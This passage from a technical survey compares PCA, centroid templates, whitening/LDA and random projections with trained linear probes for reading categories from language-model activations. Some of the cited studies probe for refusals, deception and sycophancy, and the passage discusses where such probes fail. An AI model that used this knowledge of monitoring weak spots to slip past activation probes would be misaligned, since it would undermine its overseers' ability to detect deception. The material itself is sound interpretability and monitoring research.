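The choice of data may explain part of the difference. Raunak and colleagues ran PCA on word vectors unrelated to their classification labels, while Kazei ran it on questions, many of them written to provoke refusals. If a share p of the messages belongs to one class, the class gap adds p(1 − p) times its square to the variance. On axis 2 of the two-class example, the gap adds 2.25 when half the messages are spam, but only 0.09 when 1% are, which brings the total variance on that axis to 1.09. With 1,000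 training messages, chance variation alone would give the largest irrelevant component a higher variance, about 1.7. A category can therefore rank high in a dataset built around it and fall among the minor components in ordinary text.

### Why the difference of means hides the loss

Yao and colleagues compared classifying questions from a reduced set of components with classifying them from the full activation space. Their data contained rhetorical questions from Twitter and Reddit, which people ask to make a point, and questions that seek information. Their simplest classifier scored each question along the difference between the two class means, and reducing the activations to 64 components changed its AUC by less than 0.01 across models and layers.

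They took this as a reason to use 64 components with logistic regression and a support vector machine too. But the difference of means is the classifier that PCA is least likely to harm. For equally sized classes, the variance along a direction is at least a quarter of the squared gap between the class means, so a low-variance direction can only have a small gap. The difference of means weights each direction by its gap, so it makes little use of low-variance directions even without PCA. Logistic regression can give such a direction a large weight if the classes barely overlap along it.

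In the two-class example with noisier axes, keeping 99 of the 100 components lowers the accuracy of the difference of means only from 0.622 to 0.581, but lowers the accuracy of the best linear probe from 0.935 to 0.581.

Kazei found the same pattern in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B. For refusals and wrong answers at the last layer, projecting the difference of means onto the plane of the first two components kept 96% of its length, compared with only 47% for the trained probe's direction. In the original two-class example, projecting onto component 1 alone keeps 82% of the length of the difference of means and 4% of the length of the best direction.

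Yao and colleagues also argue that components after the 64th should matter even less, because the 64th explains well below 1% of the variance. But 3,000 further components explaining 0.01% each would together explain 30%, and even a small share of the variance can be enough to hold a category. Their trained probes reached AUCs of about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Twitter questions, compared with about 0.8 for the difference of means. So 64 components are enough for a good readout of rhetorical questions, but it is unclear whether they are enough for the best one.

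A direction can also affect the model's output without being prominent among the components. Kazei found an SAE latent whose direction made the model begin its reply with the usual opening of a refusal when he added it to the activations. The first 16 components captured this direction poorly, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.37, and reaching 0.5 took about 60 components. Adding the latent to the 16-component probe left its AUC at 0.944, apparently because the probe already had the same class information from other directions.

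### The first component as a detector

A detector based on the first component needs no labels to find its direction, so it is attractive when labels are scarce. It works only if the category is the largest source of variation, which is unlikely with ordinary activations. Researchers therefore often run PCA on the differences in activations between paired texts that differ mainly in the category. Subtraction removes the effect of the topic and wording that the two texts share.

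The order of subtraction affects what PCA finds. If every difference is the true version minus the false one, centring removes their average, which is the difference of means, and PCA finds how the pairs vary around it. If the order is mixed, the category difference changes sign from pair to pair, so centring does not remove it.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports how well each of the first five components classifies such pairs. It covers nine datasets read at the answer token, and six of them again at the full stop that follows. Some of the results are:

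| Dataset | Token | Component 1 | Best other component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | Answer | 0.99 | 0.63 (component 2) |
| Statements about cities | Full stop | 0.51 | 0.97 (component 2) |
| Comparisons | Answer | 1.00 | 0.57 (component 5) |
| Comparisons | Full stop | 0.56 | 0.94 (component 4) |
| Amazon reviews | Full stop | 0.53 | 0.92 (component 2) |
| COPA (cause and effect) | Answer | 0.54 | 0.71 (component 2) |

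The first component was the best of the five, or tied for best, in 10 of the 15 cases. In the other five cases, its accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.56, which is close to chance. Moving the readout by a single token was enough to drop its accuracy from nearly perfect to close to chance. Another component still carried the information, but a researcher without labels could not have known which one.

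Labels are also needed to tell the two ends of a component apart, because u and −u are equally valid eigenvectors. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes the usual fix, which is to choose the sign that agrees with most of a set of labelled examples. The same labels can be used to compute the difference of means, which earlier work cited in the paper found often recovers directions better than PCA does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that PCA also trailed most other methods in a recent benchmark of concept detection.

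### Two-dimensional plots

As a test, plotting the first two components is the weakest of the three uses, though the plot can be good evidence when the classes separate. PCA computes the axes without the labels, so visible clusters can't result from fitting to the labels.

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) supplied true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and trained full linear probes at every layer of three models. The best probes had AUCs of 0.914 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.915 for Qwen2.5-7B. True and false answers also separated clearly in both models when he plotted the first two principal components near the layers where the probes did best.

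His plots of several other datasets at the embedding layer, in contrast, show heavily overlapping clouds. He chose the layer for each of those plots by measuring class separation as the distance between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes. This measure sometimes peaked at the embedding layer, where he suggests it reflects the words used more than whether the answer is true. The plots support the probe results, but they don't measure how much of the signal the leading components hold, and the study doesn't report the accuracy of a probe on two components.

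Kazei reports that a probe on two principal components separated refusals from wrong answers with 86.9% accuracy. Always guessing "wrong" gave 73.2%, and a probe on 16 components at the best layer gave 89.4%. In his plots, the classes mix heavily at layer 14, but the refusals form their own cluster by layer 28.

Overlap between classes in a plot of the first two principal components is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the category. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that true and false statements about cities were almost linearly separable in two dimensions by layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, but the separation collapsed for open-domain claims. The paper attributes this to wording and sentence structure, which account for most of the variance in longer and more varied sentences and so push truth out of the first two components. Likewise,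 in the two-class example with noisier axes, the classes would overlap almost completely in a plot, even though the full probe was 93.5% accurate.

### Keeping the test data out of PCA

Running PCA on the whole dataset before splitting off a test set is a form of test-to-train leakage, according to *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023). PCA doesn't use labels, but the test examples still help determine the features the classifier trains on.

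Suppose a researcher has 50 training messages and 950 test messages. Components computed from all 1,000 will be much more stable than components computed from the 50 training messages, but they will also be fitted to the test messages. The probe's test score may therefore overstate its accuracy on new messages left out of the PCA.

The error can also go in the other direction. Moscovich and Rosset (2019) show in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised pre-processing* that label-free preprocessing can bias a cross-validation score substantially, although leading statisticians had described the practice as safe. Whether the score is too high or too low depends on the data, the preprocessing, the classifier and the sample sizes, so a researcher can't correct for the bias by subtracting a standard amount.

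The remedy is to compute μ, any scaling factors and W from the training part only, and apply them unchanged to the test part. In cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, this means repeating the PCA for every split. Kazei computes both the scaling and the components this way. Yoo and Skapars apply the averages, scaling factors and components from their role-playing data to the three new datasets.

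Researchers should choose k, the number of components, on validation data or report the test score for every k they tried. Picking the k with the best test score and reporting only that score uses the test labels, which is a more direct leak than running PCA on the test activations.

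## Class averages as templates: what ignoring the spread within classes costs

PCA computes its directions from the spread of the activations, without using the labels. A centroid template uses the labels to average the activations in each class, but does not account for how they scatter around those averages. How much this reduces accuracy depends mostly on the direction of the scatter.

### From the nearest average to a linear classifier

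Let μ_c be the average training activation of class c. The nearest-centroid rule assigns a new activation x to the class with the smallest squared distance ‖x − μ_c‖². Since ‖x‖² is the same for every class, the nearest class is the one with the largest value of μ_c·x − ½‖μ_c‖². This score is linear in x, with the class average as its weights, so the rule is a linear classifier that needs no training beyond computing the averages.

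With two classes, spam (class 1) wins when its score exceeds the score of ordinary messages (class 0). If δ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference of means, the condition is

δ·x > ½(‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₀‖²) = δ·½(μ₁ + μ₀)

The rule therefore projects x onto the difference of means and compares the result with the projection of the midpoint between the two averages.

Some studies keep the projection but move the threshold. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a sentence as grammatical when δ·x is above zero. By the formula above, zero is the midpoint only if the two averages have the same length. If both averages lie far out on the same side of zero, a zero threshold can put every sentence in one class. AUC avoids this problem. One reason Bajwa and Poesio (2026) give for preferring AUC in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*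 is that logistic regression scores are centred at zero and raw projections onto the difference of means are not, so no single threshold suits both.

### Cosine similarity and whitening

A cosine template compares the angle between x and each class average and ignores their lengths. The length of x doesn't affect which class has the highest cosine, so the rule is again linear, but its weights are the averages scaled to unit length and it has no offset. If one class average is exactly three times the other, both have the same cosine with every activation, so the rule can't separate the classes, even when distance does so perfectly. Cosine also depends on where zero lies, so subtracting the overall average from every activation changes the angles but leaves all distances unchanged.

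Cosine and Euclidean distance may perform similarly in practice. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports comparable AUCs for the two on a task with 30 personas, although its classifiers compared each activation with individual training examples rather than class averages.

Neither rule accounts for the spread within classes, but linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which goes back to a 1936 paper by Ronald Fisher, does. It whitens the activations, transforming them so that the spread within classes is the same in every direction, and then applies the nearest-centroid rule. If Σ is the covariance within a class, whitening multiplies each activation x by Σ^(−1/2). The difference of means δ becomes Σ^(−1/2)δ, and projecting a whitened activation onto it gives δᵀΣ⁻¹x. In the original coordinates, LDA therefore classifies along Σ⁻¹δ,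 which is the best linear direction when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of true and false statements, used both directions under the name "mass-mean probing" and found the method about as accurate as logistic regression.

### Why the plain template scores 0.62

In the two-class example, the plain template classifies along the difference of means, (4, 3, 0, …, 0), and its accuracy is only 0.622 because of the noise on axis 1.

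Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance before averaging largely fixes this. The total variances of axes 1 and 2 are 104 and 3.25, including the gap between the classes, so rescaling changes the effective weights to 4/104 and 3/3.25, or about 0.04 and 0.92. The template then hardly uses axis 1. The second column of results shows what happens after rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees:

| Readout | Original axes | Rotated axes |
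|---|---|---|
| Plain centroids | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Centroids after rescaling each coordinate | 0.928 | 0.621 |
| Centroids after full whitening | 0.935 | 0.935 |

The category information is identical in all six cases. A score of 0.62 here reflects a failure to discount a noisy direction, not a missing category.

Rescaling fails on the rotated axes because the noise now affects both coordinates about equally. Each coordinate has a variance of more than 50, so dividing each by its variance leaves their relative weights almost unchanged. Because the noise moves the two coordinates together, only a method that uses the covariance between them can remove it.

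### When whitening makes the template and the probe coincide

The match between the whitened template and the best linear direction doesn't depend on Gaussian classes if the probe uses squared loss. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, prove this for two equally common classes with labels y = ±1. They assume that the features f have mean zero and that their total covariance, over both classes together, is the identity matrix. The expected squared error of a linear probe is then

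E[(y − w·f − b)²] = 1 − 2w·E[yf] + ‖w‖² + b²

The minimum is at b = 0 and w = E[yf]. Half of the examples have y = +1 and half have y = −1, so the best probe's w is half the difference between the class means, positive minus negative.

The theorem's whitening step uses the total covariance C and LDA uses the within-class covariance Σ, but both give the same direction. When the classes are equally common, C = Σ + ¼δδᵀ, so CΣ⁻¹δ is a positive multiple of δ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ then shows that Σ⁻¹δ and C⁻¹δ point the same way.

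The result concerns squared loss, and a logistic probe can converge to a different direction if the classes aren't Gaussian. It also assumes that the class averages and covariance are known exactly. Luthra and colleagues bound the error of centroids estimated from a few examples per class, but the bound can be very loose. In the two-class example, the bound never falls below 0.30, however many examples there are, while the whitened template's true error is 0.065.

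### Whitening real activations

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these rules on 11 language models. They gave each model correct and incorrect answers to the same TruthfulQA questions and classified the answers from the activation at the last token.

In GPT-2, the difference of means on raw activations had an AUC of 0.469, slightly worse than guessing. Standardising each coordinate raised it to 0.719. The paper attributes the low score to a few coordinates with very large values, like axis 1 in the two-class example. Standardising helped much less in the four other models with both scores reported, adding less than 0.02 to the AUC.

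Full LDA had an AUC at or below that of the standardised difference of means in all nine models tested, although in theory it should do better. Its AUC was 0.549 in GPT-2 and 0.840 in Qwen2-7B. Cho and colleagues point to two causes: LDA can produce only one direction for two classes, and it is sensitive to differences between the class covariances. The first can't explain the gap, because the difference of means is also a single direction.

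A shortage of data seems the more likely cause. The covariance matrix for Qwen2-7B's 3,584 coordinates has 6.4 million distinct entries, and the study had fewer than 2,000 answers from which to estimate them. In such a matrix, some directions appear to have almost no variance by chance, and inverting the matrix gives them very large weights. Penalised logistic regression is less affected because the penalty limits the weights. Ignoring the spread reduces accuracy, but so does correcting for a badly estimated spread. A template avoids the second problem because it requires estimates of only the two averages.

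### Two centroids in an eight-dimensional subspace

The study's best-known result is that two centroids are enough to match a trained probe. To get it, Cho and colleagues first reduced the activations with partial least squares (PLS), a method that finds the directions along which the activations vary most closely with the label. They then compared several classifiers on the eight resulting values for Qwen2-7B:

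| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.910 |
| One centroid per class | 0.913 |
| LDA | 0.913 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis (a separate covariance for each class) | 0.921 |
| Two centroids per class | 0.886 |
| Three centroids per class | 0.897 |

The scores varied by about 0.04 between the five test folds, so the first four methods are practically tied. In a separate comparison of nine models, the centroid rule matched or slightly beat logistic regression in eight. When the number of labels was reduced to 400, the centroid rule scored 0.907 and logistic regression scored 0.894. With 100 or fewer labels, the two methods were within 0.005 of each other.

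Cho and colleagues found that using several centroids per class gave lower scores than using one, and they take this as direct evidence that each class forms a single cluster. Their interpretation is plausible, but the differences are smaller than the variation between folds. Three centroids also did better than two, which would be odd if each extra centroid only added noise.

PLS used the labels to choose the subspace before the centroid rule was applied. The first PLS direction is the difference of means, computed on standardised activations, because that direction has the greatest covariance with a two-class label. The study's results support this, since in all nine models a one-dimensional PLS subspace has the same AUC, to three decimal places, as the difference of means in the full space. PLS finds each later direction by repeating the calculation on what the earlier ones leave unexplained.

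In Qwen2-7B, the difference of means alone reached 0.842, compared with 0.913 for centroids in the eight-dimensional subspace. The average gain over the nine models was 0.057, a useful estimate of what the plain template loses on real activations by ignoring the spread. By definition, the class averages don't differ along any direction perpendicular to δ, so adding such a direction to a linear classifier can help only by cancelling noise. In the two-class example, there is no gap between the classes along (3, −4, 0, …, 0), but subtracting about half of this vector from a scaled-down δ removes nearly all the noise from axis 1.

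Cho and colleagues argue that the subspace merely sharpens a separation already present in the raw residual stream, where they report scores of 0.72 to 0.91 for the difference of means. According to their appendix, those scores come from standardised coordinates, and the raw score for GPT-2 was 0.469. They also made the comparison with logistic regression inside the subspace. Their main probe, which they define on the whole hidden state, scored 0.94 on Qwen2-7B, so reducing the activations to eight values may itself have lowered the score by a few hundredths.

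They also varied the number of PLS directions and trained a probe on each subspace. All 11 models did best with between two and eight directions and worse with more:

| Model | 1 direction | Best | 32 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 (3 directions) | 0.621 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.896 (5 directions) | 0.843 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 (2 directions) | 0.939 |

The peak isn't very precise. In a second sweep on Qwen2-7B, with the same questions but slightly different settings, it was at 12 directions, with an AUC of 0.929.

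The study concludes that the information about correctness occupies only two to eight dimensions, but the fall in test AUC as directions are added may instead reflect overfitting at this number of labels. PLS fits each new direction to the training labels, and once it has captured the strongest patterns, it increasingly fits chance ones. In that case, the discarded directions may still hold information that a penalised probe could use. In GPT-2, the main probe's AUC of 0.80 was higher than any score in the sweep.

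### How close are the two directions?

Another way to compare a template with a probe is to measure the angle between the difference of means and the weights of a logistic regression. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, did this for two traits. Using 50 training scenarios for each trait, they had the model answer under an instruction to show the trait and under one to suppress it, then averaged the activations over each response. These are the cosine similarities, averaged over all layers:

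| Trait | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Herbster and colleagues attribute the lower value to overlap between the honest and dishonest responses, which were harder to separate in Qwen. When classes overlap, logistic regression turns its boundary away from the difference of means to classify more examples correctly. The same thing happens in the two-class example, where the cosine between the difference of means and the best direction is 0.61.

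The spread within classes may still matter even though the cosines are high. With about 100 responses and thousands of coordinates, many directions separate the training data perfectly, and an L2 penalty pulls the weights towards the difference of means, so the penalty may account for part of the agreement. A high cosine also doesn't guarantee similar accuracy. In the two-class example, tilting the best direction towards axis 1 until the cosine is 0.98 lowers the accuracy from 0.935 to 0.791.

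The cosine also depends on the units of the coordinates, so the two directions must be compared in the same coordinates. After whitening, the directions in the two-class example coincide, so their cosine is 1. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* gives the conversion for a probe trained on standardised activations. Dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate produces a probe with the same scores on raw activations, apart from the offset.

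Bajwa and Poesio compared logistic regression with the difference of class means on Llama-3.1-8B, using the last token of the relevant text and held-out examples from the same source as the training data. For deception, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.996 and the difference of means 0.948. For sycophancy, in which the assistant agrees with a user's false claim, the scores were 0.975 and 0.976. They chose the layer for each behaviour by how well the difference of means did there, which slightly favours that method. Ignoring the spread within classes therefore noticeably lowered the score for deception but not for sycophancy.

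The difference of means has an advantage in stability because it depends on the training data only through two averages, while logistic regression responds to every activation, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) computed each direction separately on two halves of the data. For English texts in one small model, the cosine between the halves was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for logistic regression. For Yoruba texts in the same model, both were close to zero, at 0.105 and −0.016. A less stable method isn't necessarily less accurate, since two probes can disagree on many unimportant coordinates and still rank messages almost identically. But stability helps explain why such a simple method was among the best at detecting concepts in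 AxBench, a benchmark of methods for finding and steering concepts in language models.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a "filter", because it is the easiest direction to read the concept from, and the difference of means a "pattern", because activations move that way when the concept changes. In the two-class example, the pattern is (4, 3) and the filter is (0.04, 3). The paper used a family of directions that runs from filter to pattern on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading cue, and its results improved steadily as the direction moved closer to the pattern. But it used these directions to specify a concept for training, so the results aren't evidence that the pattern classifies better.

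### Many classes and a few rivals

With hundreds of classes, the correct class's template has to score higher than all the others. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, studied this case in 36 vision, audio and language models. They scored each activation by its dot product with each class average scaled to unit length, which is the cosine template. For the language models, the classes were 320 common words in short children's stories, and the task was to identify the next word, or a masked one, from the model's activation.

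Avidan and colleagues compared class-average templates with a trained linear classifier on held-out data. The trained classifier was more accurate by an average of 0.047 in vision models, 0.063 in language models that predict the next word, 0.088 in audio models and 0.121 in language models that fill in masked words. The templates were slightly more accurate in two vision models trained on labelled images. They don't know why the gap is so much larger in the masked-word models than in the others.

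Their main experiment showed that the templates' errors came from the part of each class's scatter that pointed towards other class averages, while most of the scatter was harmless. They rotated the scatter of each class at random around its own average. This changed the scatter's direction but not its amount or the positions of the averages. In the vision model DINOv3 7B, the rotation raised accuracy on 1,000 image classes from 85.5% to 100%.

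The two-class example behaves the same way. Its scatter has a variance of 64 along the difference of means. If the same total scatter were spread evenly over all 100 axes, the variance along that direction would be 2, and the plain template's accuracy would rise from 0.622 to 0.962.

Only a few rivals matter for each class. In DINOv3 7B, a single rival was on average the strongest competitor for more than half of a class's images, and about 14 of the 999 rivals accounted for 90%. The rivals are often related in meaning. In Qwen3-32B, for example, those of "forest" include "park", "garden" and "grass". The sparsity in the paper's title refers to this small number of competing classes. The directions here come from labelled averages, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels.

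Avidan and colleagues predicted each class's accuracy with a formula based on the scatter along the class's own average and along the averages of its 20 strongest rivals. With one constant fitted per model, the predictions had a correlation of 0.955 with the measured accuracies for Qwen3-32B. Total scatter predicts accuracy much less well. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, the average scatter grew from 1.98 to 2.20 times the length of the class average, yet accuracy rose from 41% to 57%.

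### When the class averages coincide

Whitening can't help if the two class averages are the same, because δ is then zero and so is Σ⁻¹δ. This happens in a published interpretability puzzle, where a small neural network reads a short text and gives eight yes-or-no answers, such as whether the text mentions food or a country. A linear probe on a hidden layer with 64 values identified seven of the eight properties with AUCs of at least 0.995, but its AUC for "country" was 0.487. For "country", assigning each text to the nearer of the two class averages was no better than guessing, with an accuracy of 0.495.

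The network had still stored the information, since a small nonlinear classifier on the same 64 values reached an AUC of 0.987. The direction for "food" also encoded "country". The sign of the projection onto that direction indicates whether a text mentions food. Texts that mention a country lie close to zero, while texts that don't lie far out on either side, so the two groups have nearly the same average. The squared projection alone identified "country" with an AUC of 0.976.

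In this case the classes differ only in their spread, which both the template and LDA treat as noise. Comparing the template with a full linear probe wouldn't reveal the problem, because both score at chance. Quadratic discriminant analysis can detect such a category because it fits a separate covariance to each class.

The network is artificial, so it is weak evidence of how often language models store categories this way. The small gain from quadratic discriminant analysis in the study by Cho and colleagues is also only weak evidence that correctness isn't stored this way. PLS selects directions by their covariance with the label, which doesn't favor directions along which the class averages coincide, so their eight-dimensional subspace could easily have left out such a signal.

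## Random projections and other random controls

Unlike PCA and centroid templates, a random projection uses directions that don't depend on the activations or the labels. This makes it a useful control, because if k random directions carry as much category information as the k leading principal components, choosing directions by variance gave no benefit.

### Mixing every coordinate at random

A Gaussian random projection uses a matrix R with k rows and d columns, whose entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/k. The projection of an activation x is z = Rx, so each of the k values in z is a random weighted sum of all d coordinates of x. *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection* (Blum, 2006) lists perpendicular random directions and entries of +1 or −1 chosen with equal probability as alternatives that work about as well.

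For a fixed x, each value in z is normal with mean 0 and variance ‖x‖²/k. The k squared values therefore add up to ‖x‖² on average, with a typical relative error of √(2/k), which is 10% at k = 200. The same holds for the difference between two activations, so the projection roughly preserves the distances between them. If the entries of the projection matrix had variance 1 instead of 1/k, the features would be √k times as large, and a fixed penalty would restrict the probe much less.

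### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

The lemma, from 1984, goes beyond the typical error and bounds the error for every pair of points at once. For any n points and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, if k is at least a constant times ln(n)/ε², then with high probability a random projection to k dimensions keeps the squared distance between every pair within a factor of 1 ± ε. The required k doesn't depend on the original number of dimensions, d.

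In *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features*, Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021) prove the lemma in three steps. First, random projection preserves squared distances on average. Second, the relative error in a pair's squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so it exceeds the tolerance with a probability of at most 2·exp(−(ε² − ε³)k/4). Third, adding up the failure probabilities of all n(n − 1)/2 pairs bounds the chance that any pair fails.

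The machine-learning library scikit-learn has a function, *johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim*, that computes a safe number of dimensions for a random projection. For 10,000 points at 10% distortion, it gives 7,894. Gemma-2-9B's activations have only 3,584 dimensions, so the lemma's guarantee allows no compression here. The number is so high because the guarantee has to cover the worst of 50 million pairs, whereas a typical pair needs only about 200 dimensions for 10% accuracy.

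### Wide margins survive, narrow ones may not

Arriaga and Vempala (2006), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning*, applied random projection to classification, and their analysis depends on the margin between classes. Two classes are separable with margin γ if some direction w puts every message's vector x on its correct side and the cosine of the angle between w and x is always at least γ in absolute value. The margin is therefore measured relative to the length of x.

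Vempala, in *Lecture 5*, derives the extension from the preservation of lengths. For two vectors u and v of length 1,

4u·v = ‖u + v‖² − ‖u − v‖²

If the projection R changes the squared lengths of u + v and u − v by a fraction of at most ε, it changes u·v by at most ε. Let u be the separating direction w, let v be a message scaled to length 1, and set ε = γ/2. If the message's inner product with w was at least γ, the projected message's inner product with Rw is at least γ/2. Rw therefore separates the projected classes.

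A message violates this with probability at most 4·exp(−(ε² − ε³)k/4). For 1,000 messages and a 99% chance of success, a margin of 0.5 requires about 1,100 dimensions and a margin of 0.1 about 21,700, six times the width of Gemma-2-9B. The required number of dimensions grows roughly as 1/γ², where γ is the margin. Kakade's *Dimensionality Reduction and Learning* states the same condition in terms of weights. The number of dimensions grows with the squared length of the weight vector that separates the classes by a score of 1. A category on a low-variance direction needs large weights, so the guarantee is weakest for such categories.

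Shi, Shen and colleagues (2012), in *Is margin preserved after random projection?*, illustrate the failure with two positive points at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and two negative points at (−1, −1) and (1, −1). When all four are projected onto a random line, the classes remain separable half the time. Stretching the points horizontally by a factor of ten reduces that chance to 6%, even though the gap between the classes is unchanged. The margin as defined above also falls, from 0.71 to 0.10, because the points are much farther from the origin.

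Shi and colleagues also note that the classes may still separate when the bound on the remaining margin is negative, though separation is no longer guaranteed. The two-class example is such a case. A typical activation there is about 14 from the midpoint between the classes, but only 1.5 from it along axis 2, which gives a cosine of about 0.1. Some messages also fall on the wrong side, so strictly there is no margin. The lemma therefore gives no useful guarantee, and the accuracy that remains after projection must be calculated directly.

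### The two-class example after random projection

After projection, the difference between the class means is Rδ and the covariance within a class is RΣRᵀ. The best linear classifier on z therefore has an accuracy of

Φ( ½ · √( δᵀRᵀ(RΣRᵀ)⁻¹Rδ ) )

Whitening simplifies the quantity under the root. With u = Σ^(−1/2)δ = (0.4, 3, 0, …, 0) and A = RΣ^(1/2), it becomes uᵀAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹Au, the squared length of the projection of u onto the span of A's k rows. The full probe keeps all of u, whose squared length is 0.16 + 9 = 9.16.

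How much do k random rows keep? Let p₁ be the average share of squared length that their space captures along axis 1, and p the share along each of the other 99 axes. For any k-dimensional space the shares add up to k, so p₁ + 99p = k. The rows of A are ten times as large on axis 1 as elsewhere, so their space nearly contains that axis and p₁ is close to 1. That leaves p ≈ (k − 1)/99. The cross term between the two axes averages to zero by symmetry, and the average squared length is about 0.16 + 9(k − 1)/99, so

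accuracy ≈ Φ( ½ · √(0.16 + (k − 1)/11) )

| Random dimensions | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.690 | 0.778 | 0.859 | 0.905 | 0.935 |
| Corrected average over draws | 0.685 | 0.775 | 0.857 | 0.905 | 0.935 |

Two principal components reach 0.935. Random projection needs all 100 dimensions to match them, and more than 70 just to reach 0.90.

The formula is exact at k = 100 because a square Gaussian matrix is almost surely invertible, so it loses no information. The formula is least accurate at k = 1, where a single random row captures only about a third of axis 1. It gives 0.579 there, while the true average is about 0.556. A sharper estimate of the share for an axis with variance σ² is σ²/(σ² + κ), where κ is chosen so that the shares add up to k. Their sum is one of the "degrees of freedom" that *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression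 with random projections* (2023) uses in its analysis. This estimate puts p₁ at 0.99 for k = 50 and 0.91 for k = 10, so the shortcut causes little error at those values. The second row of the table uses these shares and allows for variation between draws, which lowers the average slightly because accuracy rises more slowly as the captured length grows.

The accuracy of a single random projection typically differs from the average across projections by about 0.03 at 10 dimensions and about 0.02 at 50. A researcher who uses only one random matrix as a control could easily mistake this variation for a difference between readouts.

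### Indifferent to direction, but not to noise

A Gaussian random projection favors no direction in activation space, because multiplying a Gaussian matrix R by a rotation doesn't change its distribution. Rotating the activations therefore leaves the distribution of Rx the same.

This helps when the category lies among the directions that PCA discards. In the version of the example with noisier axes, the first 99 principal components give only 0.581, while 50 random dimensions give about 0.76 and 99 give about 0.93. Each random direction contains a little of axis 2, so the projection always keeps some of it.

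A random projection also doesn't pick out the category's direction, because it treats all directions alike. With 64 random dimensions out of 3,584, the space they span contains on average only 1.8% of the squared length of any given direction, including the best one for spam. The probe on z has to rebuild its direction from k random mixtures, each of which also contains noise from all the other directions.

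High variance still affects random projections, but differently from PCA. In the original example, axis 1 supplies about half of the variance in a typical projected value. The probe in effect uses one of its k dimensions to cancel that noise, which is why the formula has k − 1. The other 98 axes are a bigger problem because there are too many to cancel. Raising their variance from 1 to 4 lowers the share of axis 2 that 50 random dimensions capture from about a half to a fifth. If their variance were 0.01 instead, a probe on just 10 random dimensions would reach an accuracy of about 0.92. A random projection therefore loses little when the scatter within classes occupies far fewer than k directions, but a lot when it is spread over many.

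### Compressing trained representations

Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025), in *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, tested random projections on three trained networks. They fine-tuned each network on a classification task, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its final representation, either at full width or after a Gaussian random projection. They also tried PCA and a projection matrix that they trained together with the classifier. These are the accuracies at the strongest compression they tried:

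| Network and task | Dimensions | Full width | Random | PCA | Trained projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, inference between two sentences | 768 → 64 | 83.74% | 83.64% | 83.70% | 83.98% |
| ViT-B/16, 100 classes of photographs | 768 → 64 | 94.02% | 93.28% | 93.98% | 93.42% |
| ResNet-50, 100 classes of small images | 2,048 → 128 | 82.40% | 80.19% | 81.21% | 80.51% |

Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov describe the loss as around 1%. That fits the two transformers, but ResNet-50 lost 2.2 percentage points. They also conclude that random projection performs on par with PCA, and that the projection therefore doesn't need to align with the directions of greatest variance. At the strongest compression, PCA was 1.0 points better on ResNet-50 and 0.7 points better on ViT-B/16, so the claim holds best for BERT. They suggest that BERT's gain of 0.19 points at 512 dimensions comes from filtering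 out noise, but they used one random seed throughout, so the gain could well be chance.

Still, BERT lost almost nothing in a twelvefold compression, while the two-class example falls from 0.935 to 0.69 in a tenfold one. Fine-tuning probably explains most of the difference. Training a network on labels tends to shrink the scatter within each labelled class at the last layer, an effect called neural collapse that Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov cite. This is the favourable case above, in which few directions carry noise. A probe for spam usually reads a middle layer of a language model that was not trained on spam labels, so there is much less reason to expect the scatter to have collapsed.

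Few studies have directly tested this readout on the residual streams of language models. The BERT result comes closest, but it uses the network's "pooler" output, which passes the final vector of one special token through another trained layer and a nonlinear function. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov did not test intermediate layers, and they say that large language models may need more dimensions because these models choose among so many possible next tokens. Comparing random projections with principal components on the same residual-stream activations, over a range of k, would take little compute.

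### Four controls called "random"

A study may report a "random baseline" and mean any of four things:

| Control | What is random | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random projection of trained activations | The k directions | Whether a readout benefits from how it chose its directions |
| Probe on an untrained network | The network's weights | How much of the score depends on the network's training |
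| Shuffled labels | The match between messages and labels | What the same procedure scores when there is nothing to find |
| Random nonlinear features | A set of nonlinear functions of the input or activation | Whether a linear readout needs learned features or merely many nonlinear ones |

Random subspaces also appear as baselines when researchers remove directions from activations, which is a separate test from reading them.

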